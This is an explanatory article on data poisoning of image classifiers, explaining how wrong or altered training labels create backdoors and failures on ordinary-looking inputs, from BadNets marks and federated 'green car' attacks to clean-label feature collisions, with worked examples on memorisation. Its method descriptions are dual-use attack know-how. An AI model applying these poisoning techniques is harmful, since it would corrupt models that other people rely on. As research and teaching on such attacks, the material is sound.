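# Natural adversarial examples from poisoned training data, and what a model learns from wrong labels

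## What are poisoned data, wrong labels and natural adversarial examples?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to change the trained model or the inputs people give it. During training, the model learns a pattern the attacker planted, and it later gives a wrong answer to an input that looks normal to a person. Most controlled experiments on this effect use image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

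### How a classifier learns from labels

A very small classifier is enough to show how training data influences a model. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). To tell 3s from 7s, logistic regression, a very simple method, uses one weight per pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score *s*. It predicts "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative, and a score far from zero means high confidence.

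Training sets the weights. Every training image has a label *y*, which is +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7, and a loss function, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), measures the mismatch between the label and the score *s*. At a score of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the image is labelled 3 and 2.13 if it is labelled 7. The program then takes a gradient step, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, it adds a small multiple of the image to the weights if the label is 3 and subtracts it if the label is 7. The multiple grows with the mismatch, so at a score of 2 an image labelled 7 moves the weights about seven times as far as it would if it were labelled 3.

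After many passes over the training set, the weights settle. People usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images kept out of training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained this same 3-versus-7 classifier and reported an error rate of 1.6%. Deep networks stack many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear functions in between, but they learn from the same loss and the same kind of weight update.

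This procedure never checks whether a label is correct. If a picture of a 7 is labelled "3", the step adds the ink of that 7 to the evidence for 3. One such error among thousands of images hardly matters, because the correctly labelled 7s push the weights back. But suppose somebody relabels as 3 all the training sevens with a short bar across the stem, the way many Europeans write them. Ink at the position of the bar is then repeatedly paired with the label 3, and the weights for 3 grow there. At test time, the classifier may well answer 3 when shown a crossed seven that a person would read as a 7. If crossed sevens are rare in the test set, the test accuracy hardly drops, so the people who trained the classifier have little reason to suspect anything.

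### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its data

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong but a person would not, usually a normal input with a small change chosen to cause the error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a different class. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found such a change that people could hardly see.

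The 3-versus-7 classifier shows why this is possible. If every pixel moves by 0.25, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score shifts by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' sizes. Each pixel changes only a little, but with 784 pixels that sum is large. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered each digit in the direction that made the classifier more likely to get it wrong, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily.

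Security researchers call this evasion. The weights stay as they are, and the attacker has to alter the input at the moment of use. Poisoning works the other way round: the attacker gets at the weights through the training data, once, before anyone uses the model. Afterwards the failing input can be a perfectly honest one from a user who has never heard of the attacker. (In a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain pattern is in the input, the attacker may also supply that pattern, the trigger.)

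The two attacks have more in common than this division suggests. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on entirely different images. In one comparison on MNIST, a second network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool one small network, but made no errors on images with random noise of a larger average size. An accident in one training run cannot explain a weakness shared by networks with different training images. The weakness must come from something their training data has in common, and poisoning attacks work by changing training data.

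### Two meanings of "natural adversarial example"

Most researchers know the phrase "natural adversarial examples" from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Natural Adversarial Examples*. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. It builds on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test in computer vision. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of those classes so that confusing any two would be an egregious mistake, and downloaded matching pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They then filtered the pictures using two ResNet-50 networks, a common type of classifier. They kept a picture only if both networks misclassified it in ten different crops and gave the correct class at most 15% confidence. Graduate students picked clear, single-object images from what remained. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank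 to 8,925 after the filter, to 1,452 after a second step that limited how often any one confusion could appear, and to 80 after selection by hand.

A freshly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and the graduate students scored roughly 90% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50's low score is partly a result of the filter, which removed the images that such networks could classify correctly. DenseNet-121 also scored about 2%, which is more informative because that network played no part in the filtering.

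That figure is now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model that scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A by matching pictures to written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. The model in *DINOv3* (2025), which learns its visual features from images without labels, scores slightly lower. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 103 public classifiers on a sample of 600 ImageNet-A images. The best scored 91.5%, and ResNet-50 still came last. These scores leave little room for improvement because some of ImageNet-A's own labels are wrong. An annotator who did not see any model's answers put the share at 10%, with a margin from 5% to 16%. If the true share is near 10%, the answers of a model that scores 92% must match a few of the wrong labels.

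In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and saw classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Training attaches a label to the whole picture, so a background that often appears with a class becomes evidence for that class, even if no attacker put it there.

The second meaning, and the subject here, is an ordinary-looking input that a model gets wrong *because somebody altered its training data*. The crossed seven is an example. The literature has no settled name for such inputs, and different papers tend to classify them as backdoors, poisoning or spurious correlations. Like the photographs in ImageNet-A, they are unmodified inputs with an obvious answer that the model gets wrong. Only the history of the training set distinguishes the two, and the person looking at the failure seldom knows it.

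### What an attacker may control

How much a poisoner can do depends on which parts of the data they can access. An annotator at a labelling company, or someone with access to the label file, may control only the labels. The relabelled sevens are an example of this kind of attack. Anyone who compares the images with their labels can detect it, because many of the labels are visibly wrong.

By contrast, someone who contributes images for others to label can change the pixels but not the labels. An honest annotator will still label each image by what it shows. Poisoning in which every altered example keeps the label a person would give it is called clean-label poisoning. In the digit example, the attacker might leave the 7s alone and add a faint bar to many of the 3s. A model trained on these images would learn to treat the bar as evidence for 3, and checking the labels wouldn't reveal the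 attack because the altered images still look like 3s to people.

Someone who supplies a complete dataset can choose both the images and the labels for as much of it as they like. Far more people can only post pictures and captions of their choice on the web and hope that a company's crawler collects them. Their material then makes up a small share of a huge dataset, and the rest of the data trains the model towards the ordinary answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether a small share can be enough to overcome that training.

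Public data makes this last position available to almost anyone. The model in *Perception Encoder* learned from 5.4 billion publicly available images and their alt text, the short description that a web page's maker attaches to a picture. The same person therefore supplies both the picture and what amounts to its label. Even one pair in ten thousand would be 540,000 pairs. Older datasets also relied on the public, though less directly. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the label of an ImageNet picture typically reflects the search query that retrieved it. People can't inspect billions of images by hand. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel just 50,000, and they report that the job was considerably harder than they expected and that a second round of checks was still going on when they published. None of this is evidence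 that anyone has poisoned these particular datasets, but it does mean that an attacker would have the opportunity, and that the attacker's wrong labels would be mixed in with many others.

### How common wrong labels are without an attacker

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, whether they come from human error, chance or an attacker. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for unintentional errors in the test data of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose label disagreed with a trained model's prediction, and five paid workers looked at each flagged example. In the two largest datasets, they looked at only a sample of the flagged examples. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers saw the given label in it. About half of the flagged examples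 were errors.

The average label error rate was at least 3.3%. MNIST had 15 errors in 10,000 digits (0.15%), and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that is often used in poisoning experiments, had an error rate of 0.54%. The rate was 5.83% for ImageNet and an estimated 10.12% for QuickDraw, which contains millions of quick sketches by internet users. In the IMDB set, 2.9% of the film reviews were labeled with the wrong verdict. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm hadn't flagged.

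Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure. A third of the images show objects from several classes, so a single label is partly arbitrary, and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class. Nearly everyone would miss some of these errors. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", and the annotators corrected it to "sidewinder", a nearly identical snake, only after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Guo compared this relabelling with an earlier one from 2020 and found that the two matched on whether the original label was correct for only 86% of the images.

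All these counts concern images used for testing. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set, which models learn from and which differs from the validation set in some respects, but it would be surprising if the training set were much cleaner. It is normal for a developer to find a few per cent of wrong labels in a training set, so an attacker can hide poisoned examples among them.

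Honest errors are also not spread evenly. A tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player", and the workers' checks confirmed that most of the errors Northcutt and colleagues found were systematic confusions of this kind. The evidence on what models do with such errors is mixed. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 of his conventionally trained classifiers got "wrong". Of these images, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. For 71% of them, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture, so in these cases the models had learned the classes well enough to contradict a bad label.

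Northcutt and colleagues tested models on mislabelled ImageNet images for which people could agree on a better label. The models that scored best against the original, wrong labels scored worst against the corrected ones, and these tended to be the larger models. For example, NASNet beat the much smaller ResNet-18 on the original labels but lost to it on the corrected ones. None of the models had trained on these images, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The larger models had apparently learned patterns in ImageNet's labelling errors and applied them to new images. However, a ResNet-50's disagreement with the original labels determined which images were included, and this may have favoured some models over others.

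If someone relabels every crossed seven as a 3, a model can use that pattern to predict the labels of other pictures, which it can't do with a single random labeling error. Does the model learn the planted pattern as part of what a 3 looks like, or does the rest of the data outweigh it?

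## How can altered training data make an ordinary-looking input fail?

Poisoning works when the rest of the training set has too few correctly labeled examples of the planted pattern to outweigh the poisoned ones. Attackers have exploited this with an artificial mark, an ordinary but rare property such as an airline's livery, and images that resemble one chosen picture only in the network's internal representation.

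### Wrong labels on images with an artificial mark

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some MNIST training digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label. They had checked that this corner is dark in every normal image.

The dark corner matters because a pixel with the value 0 leaves its weight unchanged in training. In the 3-versus-7 classifier, normal images would therefore never change the corner pixel's weight, and the marked copies alone would determine it. Suppose the marked copies are 7s labelled 3, and a typical 7 scores −4. Once the corner pixel's weight reaches 8, a marked 7 scores +4, and the classifier answers 3 with high confidence. An unmarked 7 still scores −4, because its corner pixel multiplies the new weight by 0. The marked copies also affect the weights for the digit's strokes, but the correctly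 labelled 7s counteract that effect.

Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label on a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters across the image. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the marked test digits, and its error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Marked copies making up 10% of the training set were enough for the attack to work.

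In a harder version, every marked digit had the label of the next digit up. The network had to combine the mark with the shape of the digit, because a single extra weight for the mark would favour the same class whatever the digit. It output the next digit up for more than 99% of marked images. Its average error on normal digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the mark.

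The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The marks were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks classified over 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. But with the bomb as the mark, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but a single photograph can't show how often the attack would work.

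The planted behaviour also partly survived retraining. A poisoned network adapted to Swedish signs using clean data had an accuracy of 74.9% on normal signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A clean network adapted in the same way was only 2.5 percentage points less accurate on marked signs than on normal ones.

Gu and colleagues assumed an unusually powerful attacker, a company that trains networks for its customers. In some of the digit experiments, they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the planted rule, and someone who only contributes data can't change those settings. The attack also works only when the mark is present, so someone has to edit the image or put the mark on the physical sign.

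An everyday object that could appear in anyone's photograph can take the place of the mark. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes a collection of 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven common objects, made because no public dataset showed the same object across many people. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports an easier method that uses public image collections. These already contain many pictures in which two objects appear together, and relabelling some of those pictures can turn one of the objects into a trigger without any image editing.

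### Wrong labels on a rare but ordinary property

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call a backdoor "semantic" if its trigger already occurs in some unmodified inputs, such as an unusual car colour or a particular name in a film review. They point out that such inputs must be rare, because the attacker's label for them conflicts with the true label, and a model that mislabelled a common kind of input would obviously be bad at its main task.

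The green car comes from earlier work on federated learning, where a central server sends the current model to several participants. Each participant trains it on private data and returns the changed weights, and the server averages the changes. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) simulated 100 participants training on CIFAR-10. They chose three kinds of car image already in the dataset: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). The attacker held all of these images and labelled them "bird".

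After a single round with one malicious participant, the shared model classified nearly 100% of the test images with the chosen property as birds, and its accuracy on everything else was unaffected. The attacker had trained on mislabelled cars and also enlarged its weight changes enough to offset the averaging. Without the enlargement, training on mislabelled cars failed to plant the behaviour in a single round. Over many rounds, an attacker who enlarged the weight changes and controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

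The test was also rather narrow. For each property, Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three images out of the attacker's training data and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The results show that the network learned more than the exact training pictures, but not that it would fail on green cars in general.

The planted behaviour faded once the attacker stopped participating, but the wrong label lasted longer for the striped wall than for the green car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' images, so honest training overwrites their wrong label sooner. In a parallel experiment on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, common trigger sentences also tended to lose their effect faster than unusual ones.

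Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built their attack around this difference. They define an edge case as an input whose probability under the normal data is positive but below some small threshold *p*. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset does not contain, and labelled them "truck". For a digit classifier, they took 7s from old Swedish church records and labelled them "1", much like the crossed-seven example. People easily recognize both kinds of image. Across five image and text tasks, Wang and colleagues could plant such errors when 0.5% to 1% of the participants were malicious, and in some settings they could do so with mislabelled data alone, without tampering with the weight updates.

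They then gave some of the rare images, correctly labeled, to honest participants. The attack weakened in all five tasks as the honest participants' share of these images grew, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker and the honest participants each held half.

Much of the effect depends on the ratio of wrong to right labels. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between the members of a group, and the training set contains *m* of them with the right label and *k* with the attacker's label. The loss is lowest when the network gives the attacker's label a probability of *k*/(*m* + *k*). That probability would be 0.4% for 20 mislabelled planes among CIFAR-10's 5,000 correctly labelled ones, but 67% for 20 mislabelled Southwest planes and 10 correctly labelled ones. The property must therefore be distinctive as well as rare, because if the network treated a Southwest plane like any other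 plane, all 5,000 correct examples would keep the wrong label's probability low.

Wang and colleagues also give a geometric argument. Take one layer of a network, and let Δ be the change to its weights that plants the error. For an ordinary image with layer input *x*, the output should stay the same, so Δ*x* = 0. For a rare image with layer input *x*′, the output has to shift by some amount *v* to produce the wrong class, so Δ*x*′ = *v*. Subtracting gives Δ(*x*′ − *x*) = *v*, and therefore

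‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖*v*‖ / ‖*x*′ − *x*‖.

The closer the rare image lies to an ordinary one, the larger the weight change Δ has to be. Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable Δ exists whenever the network has adversarial examples for the rare images. The proof applies only to networks with a layer that has at least as many units as there are images, and it doesn't show whether training on poisoned data would find the required weights.

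Rarity also complicates defence. Under a rule called Krum, the server keeps only the weight update closest to the others. In one test, Krum shut out the attacker, but it also never selected an update from any of the ten honest participants whose correctly labelled images of Southwest planes would have corrected the error.

This kind of failure can also happen without federated learning. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can only add examples to a training set. The attacker doesn't know what else the set contains but has similar data to practise on, and uses it to pick a group of similar inputs and add members of that group with wrong labels. Adding 126 examples raised the error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 images to 74%, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same. In a set of face photographs, 29 added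 examples raised the error in one group by 50%. The attacker did not modify the affected test images and did not need to have seen them.

Each of those figures describes one group, and other groups may be much harder to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that groups in Adult, a standard dataset of census records, differ widely in how easily they can be attacked, even when the attacks are stronger than flipping labels.

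### Correct labels on images that sit near one target

The attacks described so far leave visibly wrong labels in the training set. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted to make a network misclassify one particular test image while keeping every training label correct.

Their method depends on the last two stages of a network. The next-to-last layer turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), its internal representation. The last layer computes weighted sums of those numbers and so draws a flat boundary between the classes. Say the target *t* is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog picture *b* and looks for a poison image *p* that minimises

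‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

over all possible images *x*. The first term is small when the network represents *x* almost as it represents the fish. The second is small when the pixels of *x* remain close to those of the dog picture, and the constant β sets how much this counts. The result looks like a dog to people, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", but its internal representation lies next to the fish. This is called a feature collision. It exploits the same weakness as an adversarial example, since a small change in the pixels makes a large change inside the network.

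Retraining only the last layer leaves the representations fixed. For a weight vector *w*, the scores of the poison *p* and the target *t* can differ by at most ‖*w*‖ · ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)‖. Training moves the boundary until the poison, which is labeled "dog", falls on the dog side. The target fish is not in the training set, so no example keeps it on the fish side, and it usually ends up on the dog side too.

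Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that Google had trained on ImageNet, retraining its last layer to separate dogs from fish with 900 pictures of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one added poison image, about 0.06% of the training set. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer, while test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. The single poison image turned the boundary between the two classes by an average of 23 degrees.

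The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible.

Training the whole network changes the outcome because the representations can now shift. With a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned frog image failed to get a plane classified as a frog. Because the poison was correctly labeled as a frog, training in effect corrected the flaw in the early layers that had placed it near the plane. The network again represented the poison with the other frogs, the plane stayed among the planes, and the decision boundary hardly moved.

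To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 varied poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. This made it harder for training to separate all of the poisons from the target, so the network tended to put the target in the wrong class with them. About 60% of attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was a plane and the poisons were frogs, the rate was 53% for randomly chosen planes and 70% for planes that the network had classified correctly but with low confidence. Unusual images are again easier to attack, this time because they lie far from the other examples of their class.

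### What the attacker needs in each case

| Published attack | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison | Does the failing input need a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial mark (Gu and colleagues) | Images, labels and the training process | 10% of the training set was enough | Yes, it must carry the mark |
| Rare property, federated (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | One participant's images, labels and weight updates | 1 participant in 100 | No, if the property occurs naturally |
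| Rare group, ordinary training (Jagielski and colleagues) | Added examples and their labels | 126 points | No |
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | Pixels of some training images, plus knowledge of the network and the target | 1 image for the last layer, about 50 for the whole network | No, but it must be the chosen image |

The amounts are not directly comparable. One participant in 100 may return a much larger weight change than one image in 100 could cause. The feature-collision attacker alters only a tiny share of the data but makes up for this by knowing the network.

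The last column matters most for natural adversarial examples. A mislabelled rare group can produce failures on new photographs that nobody planned, whereas a feature collision produces one failure, on an image the attacker already has. University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a plain-language account of the same research, suggests a use at security gates, where staff can prevent tampering with the input by asking people to take off hats and sunglasses. But a camera at a gate never takes exactly the same picture twice. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that mirroring the target image cut the success rate of feature collision to 7%, from 92% in their reproduction of the original conditions.

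### How the attacks fare under realistic training

Schwarzschild and colleagues found other weak points in the clean-label attacks of that time. Developers usually crop and flip training images at random so that a network doesn't depend on exact pixels. With this and a more common training algorithm, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. Some of the poisons were also visibly altered, including a "cat" that had become unrecognisable. When they limited how much the pixels could change, trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and allowed 500 poisons (1% of the data), feature collision succeeded in 1.33% of trials. Backdoor attacks that keep every label correct succeeded in at most 2.67%.

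One newer attack, gradient matching, reached 26% in that test. It makes small changes to images, chosen so that training on them moves the weights in roughly the direction that would make the target fail. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured a much higher average of 78.94% for the same method, also with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and training from scratch. Much of the gap probably comes from what the attacker knew. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three types of network, only one of which was available to the attacker, while Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean data, the type of network and the training scheme.

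The average success rate is misleading because some attacks work much more reliably than others. Xu and colleagues tried to get each of 100 pictures of planes classified as each of the nine wrong classes. The attack worked in all eight training runs for 58.67% of these picture-class pairs, but in three or fewer runs for 17.44%.

To find out which images resist poisoning, they trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the planes that the clean networks recognised most consistently and 93.83% of the time on those they recognised least consistently. The higher rate may overstate the effect of poisoning, because the second group can include images that fail without any poison. Clean networks classified one of the easily attacked cars correctly in under 3% of checks. The lower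 rate, which is still high, better indicates whether poisoning can make a network fail on an image it would otherwise get right.

The difference between easy and hard targets grew when less of the training data was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, attacks on dogs succeeded over 96% of the time, both for the dogs that clean networks recognised least consistently and for those they recognised most consistently. With 0.1% poisoned, or 50 images, attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time on the least consistently recognised dogs and 26.3% on the most consistently recognised. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the least consistently recognised images were often the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poorly trained networks, since each class had only 500 training images.

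The study leaves out backdoors because their difficulty depends mostly on the trigger. Recent work suggests that natural triggers are less reliable than a bright pixel. *ConSeg* (2025), which studies networks that label every pixel of a scene, attributes the low success of earlier natural triggers to their weaker signal. *CIS-BA* (2025) shows physical triggers failing when the lighting or camera angle changes. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier evidence that artificial triggers added to image files work poorly on real traffic signs. All three papers propose new attacks, which is an incentive to stress the weaknesses of older ones.

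*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using masks and sunglasses as triggers in federated training of a model to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs. Changing the trigger from black to white, or the reverse, significantly changed the attack's success rate, even though the object, its position and the amount of poison stayed the same. The network responded to the colour as well as the object, so an attacker who intends any pair of sunglasses to work as a trigger may find that only some do.

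## When does a network learn a pattern in wrong labels, and when does it only memorise them?

A network learns a general rule from wrong labels when the mislabelled examples share a pattern that correctly labelled examples of the same class mostly lack. Wrong labels scattered at random share no such pattern, so the network can fit them only by memorising each one, which harms its accuracy on new images far less. The share of wrong labels in a training set is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

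### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights can show the difference. Take 10,000 training images, half of cats and half of dogs. The class signal *s* is −1 for a cat and +1 for a dog. The trigger *t* is 1 if the image contains a certain mark and 0 if it doesn't. The label *y* is −1 for "cat" and +1 for "dog". The model computes the score *a*·*s* + *b*·*t* and classifies the image as a dog if the score is positive. Training sets *a* and *b* by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels.

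Suppose 100 scattered images have the wrong label and no image contains the mark. Each of the 9,900 correctly labelled images adds (1 − *a*)² to the loss, and each mislabelled one adds (1 + *a*)². The sum is smallest when 9,900(1 − *a*) = 100(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 0.98. Cats score −0.98 and dogs +0.98, so the model still predicts the true class of every image, including the 100 mislabelled ones.

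Suppose instead that all 100 wrong labels belong to cats with the mark. The loss is then 9,900(1 − *a*)² + 100(1 + *a* − *b*)², which is zero at *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. A marked cat scores −1 + 2 = +1, so the model calls every marked cat a dog, including cats not in the training set. Ordinary cats still score −1. Without a weight for the mark, the lowest loss would be 396.

If the 100 marked images are dogs with the correct label, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 already fit every label. The mark always appears with the label "dog", but the class signal leaves no error that learning the mark could reduce. An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore has to make the class signal in the marked images harder to use.

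| Training set | *a* | *b* | Score of a new cat with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered wrong labels, no marks | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 (cat) |
| 100 marked cats labelled "dog" | 1 | 2 | +1 (dog) |
| 100 marked dogs labelled "dog" | 1 | 0 | −1 (cat) |

The training loss depends only on images and labels, not on who wrote a label or whether that person was careless, honest or hostile. Training gives the mark a large weight because doing so reduces the error, just as it would for whiskers.

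As with the Southwest planes, the ratio of wrong to right labels matters. If *k* marked cats are labelled "dog" and *m* are labelled "cat", the best fit gives a marked cat the score (*k* − *m*)/(*k* + *m*).

The two-weight model cannot memorise anything, because no weight belongs to a single image. Real networks have far more capacity, which we can imitate by giving each training image a private weight that affects only that image's score. We start all the weights at zero and take gradient steps. With the 100 marked cats labelled "dog", the first step changes *a*, *b* and each private weight in the ratio 9,800:100:1, because every image that contains a feature contributes to the change in that feature's weight. After enough steps, the model fits all 10,000 labels, with *b* at about 1.98 and the marked cats' private weights at only 0.02. A new marked cat scores +0.98, so the model still classifies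 it as a dog.

The 100 scattered errors have no shared feature that the model could use to fit them, so it memorises each one by giving the mislabelled image a private weight of size 1.98. New images have no trained private weight, so they still score −0.98 or +0.98 according to their true class.

The example can't predict how much poison a deep network needs. A deep network has to learn to detect both the class signal and the trigger from pixels, and its weights interact. It can also learn rules that no sum of two terms can express, such as the backdoor of Gu and colleagues that made a network classify each marked digit as the next one up. Private weights are an idealisation too, because whatever a network does to fit one odd image may also change its answers on similar images.

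### Deep networks can fit labels that have no pattern

The classic evidence that networks can memorise on a large scale comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and kept the training settings the same. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 85.75% on test images.

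On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. It still fitted about 90% when trained with common techniques meant to discourage memorising. But AlexNet, an older network, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when training penalised large weights, which is one of those techniques.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the networks in the experiments had.

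The experiment with partly random labels is more useful for understanding poisoning. As the share of random labels increased, the network still fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, but its test error rose gradually towards 90%. It had used whatever true pattern was left in the labels and memorised the rest.

Memorising depends on repetition. Zhang and colleagues point out that the random labels stayed the same in every pass over the data, so the network was repeatedly trained on the same wrong answers. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025) is a theoretical study of what happens when the algorithm itself adds random label noise during training. In its simplified model, the part of the weights that memorises stops growing, while the part that tracks the real signal continues to grow.

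Researchers still disagree about why a network that can memorise anything learns general rules from real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this as an open puzzle in the philosophy of learning. Even with fully random labels, a network can learn properties of the images themselves, according to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). This can speed up later training on real labels, but under some conditions the network's later layers become too specialised and slow that training.

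### Shared patterns usually come first

The gradient steps in the worked example suggest that the network should fit what many examples share before it fits individual errors. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found this in practice in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked accuracy throughout training. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked while the network still fitted the noisy training labels poorly, then fell as it fitted the rest of them. During the same period, more of the held-out images came to have an adversarial example close by.

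They also trained a network 100 times, each time from different random starting weights and for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run or incorrectly in nearly every run, as one would expect if some images fit a common pattern and others don't. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, made networks slower to memorise random labels and hardly affected accuracy on real ones. Arpit and colleagues concluded that memorising depends on the data as well as on the network and the training method.

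Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and tracked the mislabelled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images. Later it learned to repeat the wrong labels.

Their explanation is that, as in the 3-versus-7 classifier, an example changes the weights more when the prediction is further from its label. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, so the correctly labelled majority determines how the weights change. As the network improves, its predictions for correctly labelled images approach their labels, and those images almost stop affecting the weights. Its predictions for mislabelled images move further from their labels, until those images have the most influence. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens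 even in a linear classifier, provided that the data form two well-separated clusters and have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. The spare dimensions serve the same function as the private weights.

Earlier theory supports this. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) summarises work showing that deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and the noise late. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) recounts a related proof that gradient descent is robust to label noise when training is stopped early.

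*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when simple fully connected networks memorised wrong labels, based on ten training runs at each of four noise levels. After five passes through the training data, the networks predicted the true class for 96.3% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 82.8% when 80% were wrong. They repeated the wrong label for at most 3%. Memorising began around the tenth to twelfth pass and was half complete by about the twentieth. After 200 passes, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

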